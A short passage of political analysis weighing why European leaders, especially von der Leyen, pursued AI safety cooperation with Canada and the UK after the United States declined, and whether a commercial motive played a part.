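European leaders seem to have wanted Washington with them and gone ahead when it refused. At the G7 summit in France in June, von der Leyen called for closer cooperation with the United States on AI and said that both sides had an interest in introducing powerful models safely, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. In September, she told Parliament that Europe had "chosen to forge its own path" and named Canada and the United Kingdom as its partners for work on AI safety. She spoke two days after Trump's posts, but the timing is weak evidence that Europe mainly wanted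 to set itself apart from Washington, because Parliament hears this speech every September. American officials took part in the Paris talks in November, although they did not sign.

A commercial motive is possible too. Von der Leyen told Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. If Europe no longer expects to lead in AI, it loses little when those at the frontier slow down. That motive fits Brussels better than Paris, where the government was still backing Mistral.
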